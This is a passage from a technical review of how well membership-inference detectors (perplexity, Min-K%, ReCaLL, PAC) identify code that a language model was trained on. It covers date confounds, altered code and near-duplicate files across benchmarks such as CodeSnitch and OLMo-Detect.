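The first and last rows use the same models and members, so the models had memorised the same amount in both. Yet the AUC for perplexity rose by 0.16, about twice its original margin over guessing (0.078). The ranking also changed, with ReCaLL far ahead on the original non-members but behind Min-30%++ on those from 2026.

Part of the rise in AUC may come from cleaner labels in the later sets, since some of the original non-members may have had older copies in the training data. But mislabelling can't plausibly explain the whole rise. If mislabelled functions score like members, they contribute an AUC of 0.5, and about two-thirds of the original non-members would have to be mislabelled to lower the AUC from 0.738 to 0.578. The age of the code more likely explains most of the change.

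The CodeLlama results also suggest a confound, though they can't prove one. Perplexity has an AUC of 0.650 on CodeLlama-7B and 0.608 on StarCoder2-7B. The StarCoder2 family trained on The Stack, whereas CodeLlama's public documentation does not establish that it trained on either source of members. If perplexity mainly detected membership, one would expect a higher AUC on StarCoder2-7B. However, CodeLlama may have trained on much of the same public code without its documentation naming these collections. The labels would then be right for CodeLlama too, and its higher AUC might reflect stronger memorisation.

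The same problem had already appeared in tests on ordinary text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open research models trained on the Pile, a public collection. When members and non-members were Wikipedia articles from the same period, perplexity had an AUC of 0.516 for the 12-billion-parameter model. The AUC rose to 0.680 when they replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. They also chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of these later articles. The same threshold wrongly flagged 9.8% of the unseen articles from the original period. An evaluator who calibrates a detector on new code could likewise underestimate how often it wrongly flags older unseen code.

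Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed that one can often separate such sets without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier on word counts from 80% of the texts in a test set, then had it sort the remaining 20% into members and non-members. On WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia passages divided by date, it reached an AUC of about 0.99, and the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. The paper that introduced Min-K% had reported an AUC of 0.74 on this dataset. Meeus and colleagues found that developers had tested at least ten later methods on data collected this way. A good result on such data can't establish that a detector works, since the classifier did better without access to the language model.

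Differences in subject matter can skew a detector's results, just as differences in date can. Fu and colleagues drew the seen and unseen texts from different domains and scored them by perplexity. The AUC was high when the seen texts came from an easily predicted domain and the unseen texts from a harder one, and low when they swapped the domains.

### ReCaLL and its prefixes

ReCaLL does much better than the other detectors on CodeSnitch, but it is especially sensitive to how researchers choose non-members, because its prefix consists of them. Li and colleagues used 12 of CodeSnitch's own non-member functions as prefixes and left them out of the test.

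Suppose a model has memorised nothing, and the prefix contains examples that use a library from 2024. Another function that uses this library becomes easier to predict, and its average log-probability rises from −1.2 to −1.0. An older function unrelated to the prefix stays at −1.1. In the difference form of the ReCaLL score, L(x) − L(x | P), the new function gets −0.2 and the old one gets 0. ReCaLL therefore correctly ranks the old function as the more likely member, but only because the prefix resembles the new function and not the old one.

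An analysis of shared token sequences supports this account. The prefixes shared some sequences of four or more tokens with the non-members but none with the members. Li and colleagues then took prefixes from other GitHub projects, which removed the longer shared sequences for both groups. The AUC on StarCoder2-7B barely changed, from 0.830 to 0.829. This rules out long shared sequences as the main cause. However, the new prefixes met the same criteria, so they still came from the same period as the non-members, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of dates.

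Meeus and colleagues tested ReCaLL on members and non-members that could not be told apart by date. Researchers had earlier generated artificial text passages, inserted some into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and held back others, which served as non-members. ReCaLL's AUC was 0.508 for passages inserted 10 times, 0.538 for 100 times and 0.591 for 1,000 times. Plain perplexity scored 0.509, 0.538 and 0.592, so ReCaLL had no advantage here, which shows that its lead depends on the test. Because these passages were unusual text and not code, we can't tell from this result how much of the 0.796 on CodeSnitch is spurious.

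### Fairer comparisons

To remove the date problem, researchers can split one dataset at random, train a model on one part and use the other as non-members. Duan and colleagues did this with the Pile, testing five detectors on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No detector reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub. There, perplexity reached 0.678 on the largest model and zlib reached 0.690, which might suggest that code is easier to detect than prose.

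Duan and colleagues doubted this. Code is very repetitive, with licence notices, function definitions and HTML tags recurring across files. On average, 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out GitHub file also appeared in the training data. To get cleaner non-members, the researchers had discarded held-out texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. For GitHub, this left mostly unusual files, which a model would find hard to predict anyway. A stricter filter, with a limit of 20% overlap, raised the AUC for zlib from 0.690 to 0.908.

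Meeus and colleagues applied their word-count classifier to the same GitHub data. On a plain random split it did no better than guessing (0.507), but after the filtering it reached 0.679, almost the same as perplexity. The comparison favours the classifier, which had labelled examples to learn from, unlike perplexity. But the classifier's improvement shows that the filtering alone had made the two groups distinguishable, so GitHub's apparent advantage is poor evidence that detectors work on code.

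Without filtering for overlap, much of a non-member's text is already in the training data, so a detector may fail because the non-member label means little. Filtering leaves non-members that are unusual, and a detector may identify them for that reason alone.

The tests by Fu and colleagues illustrate the first difficulty. They reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection, identified eight assumptions behind the methods and tested three of them:

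- A model gives seen text a higher probability than unseen text.
- It ranks the actual next tokens of seen text among its top predictions.
- It is more certain about what comes next in text it has seen.

One study used random splits of the training data, including GitHub code from the AlgebraicStack dataset in Coq and Isabelle, two languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. On OLMo-2-7B, an open model, the average AUC over all the measures was 0.490 for Coq and 0.533 for Isabelle, the lowest and highest averages among the nine subsets sampled from AlgebraicStack.

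Fu and colleagues suspect that models learn the general distribution of their pretraining data rather than memorising individual items. It may also be that much of the content of the "unseen" proofs in their test was already in the training data. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) later looked for non-members in the same dataset for *OLMo-Detect*, they required less than 20% overlap with the training data, and no candidate qualified.

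Shi and colleagues built OLMo-Detect to avoid this dilemma. They filtered the non-members strictly, then chose members to match them. For code, the non-members were Python and Java files that narrowly missed the quality standard for OLMo 2's training data, such as a minimum of two GitHub stars, and the members were files that narrowly met it. A search procedure then selected members with word frequencies and lengths similar to those of the non-members. A word-count classifier scored 0.50 on the resulting code, so the matching had removed the differences that such a classifier can find. The researchers did not match the code files by date, but they also did not choose the two groups from different periods.

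Across 15 detectors that need no labelled examples and three that do, the best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores. On pretraining data alone, averaged over four sources including code, perplexity reached 0.56, zlib 0.59 and Min-K%++ 0.51. Deliberately mismatching members and non-members moved AUCs by as much as 0.42, more than the gap between guessing and ReCaLL's average on CodeSnitch. The code portion has only 156 members, too few to measure small differences between detectors, but the pretraining results as a whole suggest that perplexity's 0.612 on CodeSnitch is, if anything, an overestimate.

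### Repetition, fine-tuning and larger models

Detectors do better when a model has seen the same text many times. Duan and colleagues found that AUCs rose as models made more passes over the same data. In the CroissantLLM experiment, the reference score rose from 0.542 for passages inserted 10 times to 0.704 for those inserted 1,000 times. A popular benchmark may have many copies online, so its problems could be easier to detect than the ordinary functions in CodeSnitch. A new or obscure benchmark would not have this advantage.

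Data used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, can also be easy to detect. Fu and colleagues tested a medical model on nine subsets of its fine-tuning data. Perplexity separated seen from unseen items almost perfectly (AUC 0.994) on the subset with the highest average AUC across all their measures, but reached only 0.589 on the subset with the lowest average. In OLMo-Detect, curated maths problems, including the training portion of the GSM8K benchmark, were likewise much easier to detect than other material. Benchmark-like data may therefore be easier to detect than pretraining averages suggest, although neither result concerns code.

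The models in all these tests are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The eight in CodeSnitch date from early 2024 or before, and the largest has 33 billion parameters. OLMo-Detect is a newer test, but its largest model has 32 billion. Detection does seem to improve with model size, up to a point. In the DeepSeekCoder family, the AUC for perplexity rises from 0.568 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.634 at 33 billion. In OLMo-Detect, overall scores improved up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Larger models can memorise more, but developers also train them on more data, and Duan and colleagues found that detection became harder as the amount of training data grew. These results don't show which effect would be stronger in today's largest models, and researchers cannot run the same controlled tests on a model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

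## What happens when the code shown to a detector has been altered?

The tests so far showed the detector each member exactly as it appeared in the training data. An evaluator may not have that version. The maintainers of a benchmark may have tidied up a published solution, for example, so that the model trained on one version and the detector sees another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Training Data Detection in AI Coders*, an earlier version of the CodeSnitch study, reproduced this situation by altering CodeSnitch functions and running the detectors on the altered copies. The models had still trained on the originals. (The reverse case, where the altered copy is in the training data, needs different experiments.)

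### The alterations

All the edits are meant to leave a function's behaviour unchanged. The examples below apply them to `sum_n`, which adds the numbers from 1 to n.

| Alteration | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting | Runs a code formatter with random style settings, which changes spacing and indentation | `total += i` becomes `total+=i` |
| Renaming with synonyms | Replaces names with randomly chosen synonyms | `total` becomes `aggregate` |
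| Renaming with random strings | Replaces every name with eight random characters | `total` becomes `qzvkxwpt` |
| Substitution | Replaces statements with equivalent ones from a fixed list of patterns | `while i <= n:` becomes `while (i <= n) == True:` |
| Combined | Renames with synonyms, then substitutes statements | both of the changes above |

Li and colleagues measure substitution by line similarity, the share of lines that stay the same. They used levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which in a 20-line function means changing 2, 6 or 10 lines. The combined alteration uses 0.8. The rules they later wrote to undo these substitutions suggest that the patterns include needless additions such as `and True`, long-winded conditions, unusual loop forms and unnecessary temporary variables.

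### Altering only the members

In their first test, which they call Setting 1, Li and colleagues altered only the members and still counted them as members. The table gives the AUCs for Python functions on StarCoder2-7B.

| Members | Perplexity | Min-30%++ | Reference | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.608 | 0.601 | 0.597 | 0.830 |
| Reformatted | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.839 |
| Renamed (synonyms) | 0.548 | 0.565 | 0.567 | 0.811 |
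| Substituted, 0.9 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.588 | 0.766 |
| Substituted, 0.7 | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.589 | 0.735 |
| Substituted, 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.730 |
| Combined | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.602 | 0.699 |

Reformatting the code hardly affected how well perplexity detected contamination, but renaming removed more than half of its margin over guessing. Renaming with random strings worsened every detector's performance more than renaming with synonyms did, and it left several performing close to the level of guessing.

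Substituting a tenth of the lines lowers the AUC for perplexity by 0.091, but going from a tenth to a half lowers it by only another 0.034, so the loss is not proportional to the number of changed lines. Li and colleagues do not explain this. The tool may alter more of the code than the line count shows, or a few odd statements may be enough to make most members rank below the non-members they used to rank above.

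An AUC of 0.466 means that a random altered member scores above a random unaltered non-member in only 46.6% of pairs. After alteration, code from the training set tends to score as slightly less familiar than code the model has never seen. An evaluator could in principle do better than guessing by reversing the verdicts, but would need to know in advance that only the members had been altered.

Duan and colleagues found the same reversal in ordinary text. They replaced 5% of the tokens in members with similar ones and set a perplexity threshold that flagged 10% of true non-members. The same threshold flagged only 2.5% of the altered members from scientific papers and 2.3% of those from Wikipedia, so the altered members looked less like training data than true non-members did.

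An AUC below 0.5 can also have other causes. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.384 for perplexity on Pythia-2.8B with unaltered Python functions. The member functions averaged 14 lines and the non-members 25. A longer function gives the model more context for its later tokens, which may have made the non-members easier to predict.

### Other models and languages

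Perplexity's detection performance drops by a similar amount on all four models for which Li and colleagues report full results. The C++ and Java rows below come from StarCoder2-7B.

| Model or language | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, renamed | Perplexity, combined | ReCaLL, original | ReCaLL, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.461 | 0.790 | 0.640 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.608 | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.830 | 0.699 |
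| CodeLlama-13B | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.813 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 0.634 | 0.558 | 0.473 | 0.806 | 0.642 |
| C++ | 0.541 | 0.488 | 0.446 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Java | 0.660 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.842 | 0.801 |

Li and colleagues describe the trends in C++ and Java as largely consistent with those in Python. The overall direction is the same, but the details differ. In Java, perplexity stays above 0.58 under every alteration, and adding substitution to renaming barely lowers it further. Renaming hurts detection more than light substitution does in both C++ and Java, but less in Python. The substitution patterns suit some languages better than others, so a similarity of 0.9 may not mean the same amount of disruption in each.

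ReCaLL loses 0.131 in Python under the combined alteration but only 0.033 in C++ and 0.041 in Java. The small losses are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because only the members were altered and ReCaLL keeps any advantage it gets from prefixes of the same date. The size of the drop also varies with the model. On a smaller sample of 300 members and 300 non-members, ReCaLL fell under the combined alteration from 0.811 to 0.508 on CodeLlama-7B and from 0.777 to 0.404 on DeepSeekCoder-1.3B.

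AdvPrompt-MIA's AUC on Java instead rises, from 0.611 on the original functions to 0.649 under the combined alteration. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* explains that the detector makes its own changes to each snippet, including adding number suffixes to names, unused variables and extra print statements. These changes may have a different effect on a snippet whose names have already been altered, but nobody has tested whether this explains the rise.

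### Altering members and non-members alike

In a one-sided alteration, only the members are altered, so the test compares altered code with unaltered code. Even if the altered members kept every sign of having been in the training data, a detector could still rate them less likely to be training data than the non-members, simply because altered code is harder to predict.

The eight average log-probabilities used earlier to explain the AUC show how this happens. Suppose that renaming lowers every score by exactly 0.45.

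| | Scores before renaming | Scores after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Members | −0.5, −0.7, −0.9, −1.6 | −0.95, −1.15, −1.35, −2.05 |
| Non-members | −0.6, −1.1, −1.4, −1.9 | −1.05, −1.55, −1.85, −2.35 |

Before renaming, the member scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.69. Renaming only the members reduces this to 7 of 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.44. Renaming both groups leaves every gap between a member and a non-member unchanged from the original, so the AUC is still 0.69.

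In another test, Setting 3, Li and colleagues applied the same alteration to both groups. Perplexity on StarCoder2-7B had an AUC of 0.591 for the original code, 0.605 after reformatting and 0.577 after renaming. The starting value differs a little from the 0.608 in the one-sided test, so changes are best compared within each test. Renaming lowered the AUC by 0.060 when only the members were renamed and by 0.014 when both groups were. About three-quarters of the one-sided loss therefore came from comparing renamed code with code that still had its original names.

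Heavier changes do reduce the separation between the groups. Under the combined alteration, most detectors fall to about 0.55, and ReCaLL falls from 0.786 to 0.711. Perplexity loses about 0.04, compared with 0.142 in the one-sided test. ReCaLL loses 0.075, more than half of the 0.131 it lost in the one-sided test, so the mismatch between altered and unaltered code explains a smaller share of the one-sided loss for ReCaLL than for perplexity.

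The effect of substitution alone is less certain because the two versions of the study report different results. In the earlier version, two-sided substitution lowered Min-30%++'s score from 0.611 to 0.511, which is close to random guessing. In the later version, the score fell from 0.574 to 0.560.

Li and colleagues also tried python-minifier, an existing tool that compresses Python code and renames local variables, on both groups of the smaller sample. The AUC for perplexity fell from 0.636 to 0.615 on CodeLlama-7B and rose from 0.582 to 0.600 on StarCoder2-3B. ReCaLL's AUC fell more, from 0.810 to 0.738 on CodeLlama-7B and from 0.799 to 0.741 on StarCoder2-3B. These results agree with the main two-sided results, which matters because the researchers did not write the tool themselves.

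The two-sided test shows that renaming leaves most of the difference between CodeSnitch's members and non-members in place, but it does not establish that the model's memory of the code survives renaming. The two groups also differ in age, and renaming a function's variables does not change the libraries it calls, which can reflect when it was written. A detector that partly responds to this age gap would therefore keep its AUC too.

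Even if the AUC is stable, an evaluator may need a different threshold. In the example above, a threshold of −1.0 flags three members and one non-member before renaming. After both groups are renamed, it flags one member and no non-members. Moving the threshold to −1.45 restores the original result, but the evaluator has to know about the renaming and have some renamed non-members to calibrate on.

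### The cost of an edit

Nobody has directly measured how much of the drop in a renamed function's score comes from lost memory and how much from less natural wording. Nik Khah (2026) did something close to this for English prose in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, changing one word to a near-synonym in each of 92 sentences from novels in the OLMo-2 models' training data and checking that the new sentences did not occur in that data. The original had the higher average log-probability in at least 92% of pairs. The median gap was about 0.4, meaning the original's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable on average.

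If the gap came from memory, it should be wider for sentences that the models had seen more often. For the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it was about the same whether a sentence had appeared a few times or several hundred times. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap rose from 0.33 to 0.57, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The gap grew clearly with model size only for a set of twelve famous lines, most of which had around a thousand copies or more. At ordinary levels of repetition, then, most of the gap arose because the original word suited the sentence better than its replacement. Code may differ, but a hastily chosen replacement for a variable name would probably also fit worse than the original.

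### Why names matter more than layout

The toy function `def add(a, b): return a + b` had an average log-probability of −0.788. Suppose someone renames the function and its parameters, producing `def plus(x, y): return x + y`. The model's probability drops from 0.02 for `add` to 0.005 for `plus`, from 0.40 for `(a` to 0.10 for `(x`, and from 0.80 for `b` to 0.75 for `y`. The other probabilities stay the same. The sum of the log-probabilities falls from −7.88 to −10.72, and the average to −1.072.

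Almost all of this change comes from two tokens, the new function name and the first parameter. A new name is hard to predict only the first time it appears. When `x` and `y` appear again after `return`, the model can copy them from the previous line, so they are as predictable as `a` and `b` were.

The effect is largest when the new name is a random string. For a name of eight random lowercase letters, no model can do better on average than a probability of 1 in 26 per letter. The first use of the name therefore lowers the sum by about 8 × ln 26, or 26, which is more than three times the total for the whole original line. The name also gives no clue to the variable's purpose, so the code that follows becomes harder to predict.

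Code models are least certain about names, even before any renaming. In *Multi-task Learning based Pre-trained Language Model for Code Completion* (2020), an early model for Java predicted 48% of identifiers correctly, compared with 87% of keywords and punctuation marks. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) found that names make up a larger share of generated tokens at positions where the model is less certain. Renaming doesn't change the tokens that syntax fixes or makes very likely, such as a closing bracket or the colon after a function's parameters. Li, Chen and colleagues classed 38.4% of the tokens in their Python test set as this kind.

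Names may also provide much of the evidence that a file was in the training data, because they record arbitrary choices by the programmer. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect which files code models were trained on. The winning entry, SERSEM, gives more weight to long identifiers, comments and text strings, and less to routine syntax. On StarCoder2-3B it reached an AUC of 0.773, compared with 0.594 for perplexity.

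Names can't explain all of this gain, because SERSEM also reads the model's internal activations. The test data is also a problem, because the organisers kept only files that a word-count classifier had assigned to the wrong group. This removes the obvious differences in wording but can leave the opposite differences, which a trained detector could learn. If SERSEM does get much of its accuracy from names, renaming should hurt it more than it hurts most detectors, but the competition did not test this.

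Reformatting changes the token sequence too. In an example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), inserting a space before `factorial` in a method call changes the tokens from `.factor` and `ial` to `.` and ` factorial`. Li, Deng and Nie applied many such harmless changes to the inputs of nine models and checked whether the models' answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the strongest model they tested, this happened for about 6% of the changed inputs on average and for up to 60% under one rewriting rule.

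So formatting does affect a model, but it has little effect on an average over a whole function. A formatter applies one style throughout, so once the model has seen the first line or two, it can usually predict the spacing of the rest. Many files in its training data will also have used similar conventions. Reformatting also leaves the names unchanged, and they are harder to predict than the spacing.

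Substituted statements also make detection harder because programmers rarely write code like `while (i <= n) == True:`, so the `== True` raises perplexity whether or not the model has seen the function before. This helps explain why perplexity remains effective under two-sided reformatting and renaming but does worse when the alteration also includes substitution.

### Scores that compare

A relative score can cancel some of the added difficulty. In the earlier example, a smaller reference model gave the `add` function an average of −1.10, for a reference score of 0.31. If renaming lowers the larger model's average to −1.072 and the smaller model's to −1.39, the score becomes 0.32. The new names are harder for both models to predict, and the subtraction removes most of that shared difficulty.

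This matches the StarCoder2-7B results, where the reference score is 0.597 on the original code and 0.602 under the one-sided combined alteration. Duan and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary text. At the threshold that flagged 10% of non-members, the reference score flagged 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia members, while perplexity flagged 2.3%.

But the cancellation isn't reliable. On DeepSeekCoder-33B, where the reference score works best, the combined alteration lowers its AUC from 0.656 to 0.594. On CodeLlama-13B, the score changes little only because it was no better than guessing before the alteration. At best, a score that stays stable in this way has an AUC of about 0.6.

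ReCaLL also subtracts, and the new names are present with and without the prefix. However, Li and colleagues suggest that the model picks up a formatting style from the prefix and then makes errors when the snippet uses a different one. This could explain a slight loss under two-sided reformatting.

Neighbour comparison, the other relative score, fails on altered code. In the earlier version of the study, one-sided reformatting alone lowered it from 0.564 to 0.496 on StarCoder2-7B. Some of the edits that produce an altered snippet's neighbours may make the code more natural, which would shrink the difference between the snippet and its neighbours. Li and colleagues later changed how they generated neighbours to suit code better, but the score still reached only 0.538 under the two-sided combined alteration.

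### Changing which copies count as members

In Setting 2, the labels depend on which clone types count as members. Under the verbatim rule, only the original functions are members. A Type-1 rule adds their reformatted copies. The non-members are then the renamed and rewritten copies of the same functions, plus CodeSnitch's usual non-members in original and reformatted versions. A Type-2 rule also counts the renamed copies as members, and a Type-3 rule adds the rewritten ones. The table gives AUCs for Python on StarCoder2-7B.

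| Rule | Perplexity | Reference | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies in the test | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.830 |
| Verbatim | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.769 |
| Type 1 | 0.666 | 0.525 | 0.779 |
| Type 2 | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.760 |
| Type 3, similarity 0.9 | 0.610 | 0.530 | 0.737 |
| Type 3, similarity 0.7 | 0.621 | 0.523 | 0.738 |
| Type 3, similarity 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.551 | 0.735 |

Perplexity has a higher AUC under the verbatim rule than in the test without altered copies, although the detector and the model are the same. When the non-members consist of several groups, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs against each group, weighted by group size, so adding a group of non-members that is easier to tell from the members than the existing ones raises it.

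In the eight-score example, the original members have an AUC of 11/16 against the original non-members and 13/16 against their own renamed copies. If the renamed copies count as non-members, the overall AUC rises from 0.69 to 24/32, or 0.75. The increase comes from telling edited code from original code. Nik Khah warns about this in tests on prose, where testing whether a detector can tell an original sentence from a one-word edit would give a score above 0.9, even for sentences the model had seen only once.

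The verbatim rule instead lowers the AUC of ReCaLL and the reference score. In the one-sided test, both still ranked altered members above most non-members. The verbatim rule counts those altered members as non-members, so their high scores become errors. ReCaLL's AUC falls most in the languages where it had been most robust, from 0.857 to 0.719 in C++ and from 0.842 to 0.724 in Java. Perplexity's AUC in Java also falls, from 0.660 to 0.624, because altered members there still tended to outscore non-members.

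So a detector can score higher on this test by failing to recognise altered code than by recognising it. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants a verbatim or Type-1 verdict, but it makes the test a poor measure of robustness. Li and colleagues suggest that the lowest AUCs here, about 0.6 for most detectors, probably give a better estimate of worst-case performance. But an evaluator who unknowingly tests a renamed and rewritten member against ordinary code is in the one-sided situation, where perplexity scored 0.466.

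As the rule for what counts as a clone widens, the altered copies move from the unseen group to the seen group, one kind at a time. Under the widest Type-3 rule, the test is close to one where both groups have been altered and the different kinds of edit are pooled together. The AUC for perplexity is then back to 0.611, about where it started.

### Edits outside the tests

None of these experiments covers Type-4 clones, such as the formula that replaces the loop in `sum_n`, and CodeSnitch gives no figures for them. A detector based on token probabilities would have little evidence to use, because such clones share so few tokens. In one of the fine-tuning experiments in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), which used news text, near-copies in the training data triggered many false positives, but paraphrases that shared almost no wording triggered hardly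 any. This suggests that a detector would also rarely flag Type-4 clones.

The edits are also mostly artificial. Programmers don't choose synonyms at random or add `== True` to a working condition. A careful person, or a language model asked to tidy up the code, would choose names that fit, which could make the code more predictable than the original. A one-sided alteration of that kind would raise scores, so an unseen function that someone had cleaned up could look like training data.

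Full results for altered code cover only four of the eight models, all open and now dated. Li and colleagues report the alteration results as AUCs and do not give the share of altered members that a detector catches at a low false positive rate. For most detectors, that share was already small on unaltered code.

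## Does a near-copy in the training data leave the same trace as the original?

Li and colleagues used models trained on the original functions and altered the code they gave to the detectors. With real benchmarks, the two versions usually differ because someone copied a solution into another repository and fixed a bug or added a method, and the edited copy ended up in the training data. The evaluator then tests the model on the published version, which was not in the training data in exactly that form.

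Copies of this kind often cross project boundaries. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) reports that in one large Java dataset, 8.9% of the test files had duplicates in another part of the dataset, even though the split kept each project's files together. When the split did not keep them together, the share averaged 24.1%.

The most direct evidence on near-copies of code comes from *AST-PAC* (Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026). Its figures show that detectors flag near-copies of training files about as well as they flag exact copies. The figures do not support the paper's conclusion that "provenance survives refactoring", meaning that restructuring code does not hide its presence in the training data.

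### What counts as a near-member

The Java test files come from a collection that Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Heap*. The collection contains code in 57 languages under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. Developers of code models usually try to exclude such code from their training data, but some gets in. Katzy and colleagues therefore flagged every file with an exact or near duplicate in public training collections such as The Stack v2, which was used to train the StarCoder2 models.

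They removed comments and whitespace before comparing files, so their "exact" duplicates include Type-1 clones. To find near duplicates, they split the remaining text into overlapping seven-character sequences and estimated the Jaccard similarity between the two files' sets of sequences. Files with a similarity above 0.7 counted as near duplicates. They set the search to miss few duplicates and accepted some false matches as a result.

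This rule tolerates some edits much better than others. Suppose a stripped file has 2,000 characters and no repeated sequences. It would still pass if a programmer added more than 800 characters in one place. But renaming a ten-letter variable replaces 16 sequences each time the name occurs, so about 22 occurrences would bring the similarity down to 0.7.

A copy with all its names changed will almost never pass. After stripping, the original `sum_n` has 49 seven-character sequences and the renamed version, `add_up`, has 46. They share only four, all from around the words `while` and `return`, so their similarity is 4/91, or 0.04. Under this rule, such a copy would count as a non-member even if the model had trained on the original.

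### Comparing a file with scrambled copies

Koohestani and colleagues tested perplexity and a detector called Polarized Augment Calibration (PAC). PAC first computes a gap, d(x), which is the mean log-probability of a file's most predictable 5% of tokens minus that of its least predictable 30%. In the `add` example, the most predictable token has a log-probability of −0.051 and the three least predictable average −2.146, so the gap is 2.09. As with Min-K%, the least predictable tokens should be less surprising in code from the training data, which should make the gap smaller.

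PAC then corrects for the difficulty of the code by making five scrambled copies x̃₁, …, x̃₅, in which it swaps about 30% of the tokens at random:

PAC score = (1/5) Σ d(x̃ᵢ) − d(x)

(Koohestani and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) If the scrambled copies of the `add` function had an average gap of 5, the function's score would be 2.91.

Random swaps usually break the syntax of code. One swap can turn the function into `def add(a, return): b a + b`, and any code model would assign that a low probability, whether or not it had memorised the original. The syntax-tree variant, AST-PAC, avoids this by parsing the program into a tree of nested parts and swapping parts of the same kind, such as two literals or two statements. Swapping the literals in `sum_n` gives `total = 1` and `i = 0`, so the code is still valid but returns the wrong sum.

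AST-PAC helped on large and complex files, where ordinary PAC gets worse, but did less well on small files because they have few parts to swap. Koohestani (2026) reports in *The Poisoned Chalice*, the thesis behind the study, that in the syntactically simplest files AST-PAC typically changed about 5% of the code, compared with about 35% for random swaps. The scrambled copies were then too close to the original to give much basis for comparison. AST-PAC also did worse on code rich in names and comments. These patterns were similar for exact and near-members.

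### Nearly equal scores

For the thesis, Koohestani started with 50,000 files in each of three groups: exact members, near-members and non-members. He then sampled about 12,500 files covering a range of sizes and structures. The later study added a fourth model, StarCoder2-7B, which specialises in code, as do two of the original three. The other, SmolLM3-3B, is general-purpose. The table gives the AUC for separating each group of members from the non-members.

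| Model | Perplexity, exact | Perplexity, near | PAC, exact | PAC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum-4B | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.712 | 0.679 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.622 | 0.629 | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.634 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.672 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.578 |

PAC's AUC on StarCoder2-7B is only 0.006 lower for near-members than for exact members. The largest drop is on Mellum, where PAC loses about a sixth of its margin over guessing. With perplexity, near-members have a slightly higher AUC than exact members on three of the four models. These differences are small enough to be noise, but if the scores mainly reflected memory of the exact text, one would expect near-members to have a consistently lower AUC.

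### Did provenance survive refactoring?

Koohestani and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that models memorise a program's underlying structure or distinctive syntax as well as its exact tokens. They suggest that an auditor could therefore detect infringement even after someone had refactored the code (reorganised it without changing its behaviour).

But the study did not test refactoring. The near-members were files that happened to resemble a member, and the researchers did not sort them by the kind of edit. Many may be other versions of the same file with a method added. Any heavily refactored file would have fallen below the threshold and been counted as a non-member.

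Some near-members may also have no real connection to a training file. Koohestani warns that small files can match because they share boilerplate, the standard code that appears in many programs. Models can easily predict boilerplate wherever it occurs, so such a file could look like training data even if no version of it was used in training.

A more serious problem is that the members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to the model's memory. *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples* (Jónsson, 2026), a thesis from the same university, examined 50,000 exact members and 50,000 non-members from The Heap's Java files. A word-count classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.915. On the same files, perplexity reached 0.652 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.643 on Mellum, and the best Min-K% setting reached 0.693 and 0.700, respectively.

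Jónsson suggests two causes. The Stack v2 was meant to exclude copyleft code, so the members are files that its licence filter missed, while many of the non-members are files it caught. The non-members may also be newer, because The Heap was collected later. A near-copy of a member would probably share many of its features, such as its libraries or the lack of a clear licence notice. A detector that responded only to these features would give exact and near-members similar scores, as in the table.

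To reduce the differences, Jónsson kept only files that the word-count classifier had trouble classifying. A newly trained classifier still reached an AUC of about 0.66 on these files, while Min-K% fell to 0.614 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.631 on Mellum. Jónsson concludes that the detectors would do no better than guessing on properly matched groups. The results don't prove this, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the detectors did not, but they make an AUC of 0.66 or 0.71 on these files weak evidence of memorization, for both exact and near-members.

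Jónsson did not test PAC, but another experiment suggests that its score depends heavily on the choice of files. Dikici, Kara and colleagues (*SERSEM*, 2026) ran PAC on StarCoder2-3B with data from the competition that their own detector won. PAC's AUC on Java was 0.464, compared with 0.662 for exact members in the AST-PAC study. The organisers' filtering may have reversed the usual differences between the groups, so 0.464 is not a fair estimate of PAC's accuracy either.

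In *The Illusion of Ability*, a student project by Vasilescu, Min-K% separated members from distinct non-members with an AUC of 0.79, but from near-duplicates with an AUC of only 0.62. Telling near-duplicates from members was therefore much harder, though not impossible. As in the other studies, the remaining difference could come from memorization or from how the files were selected.

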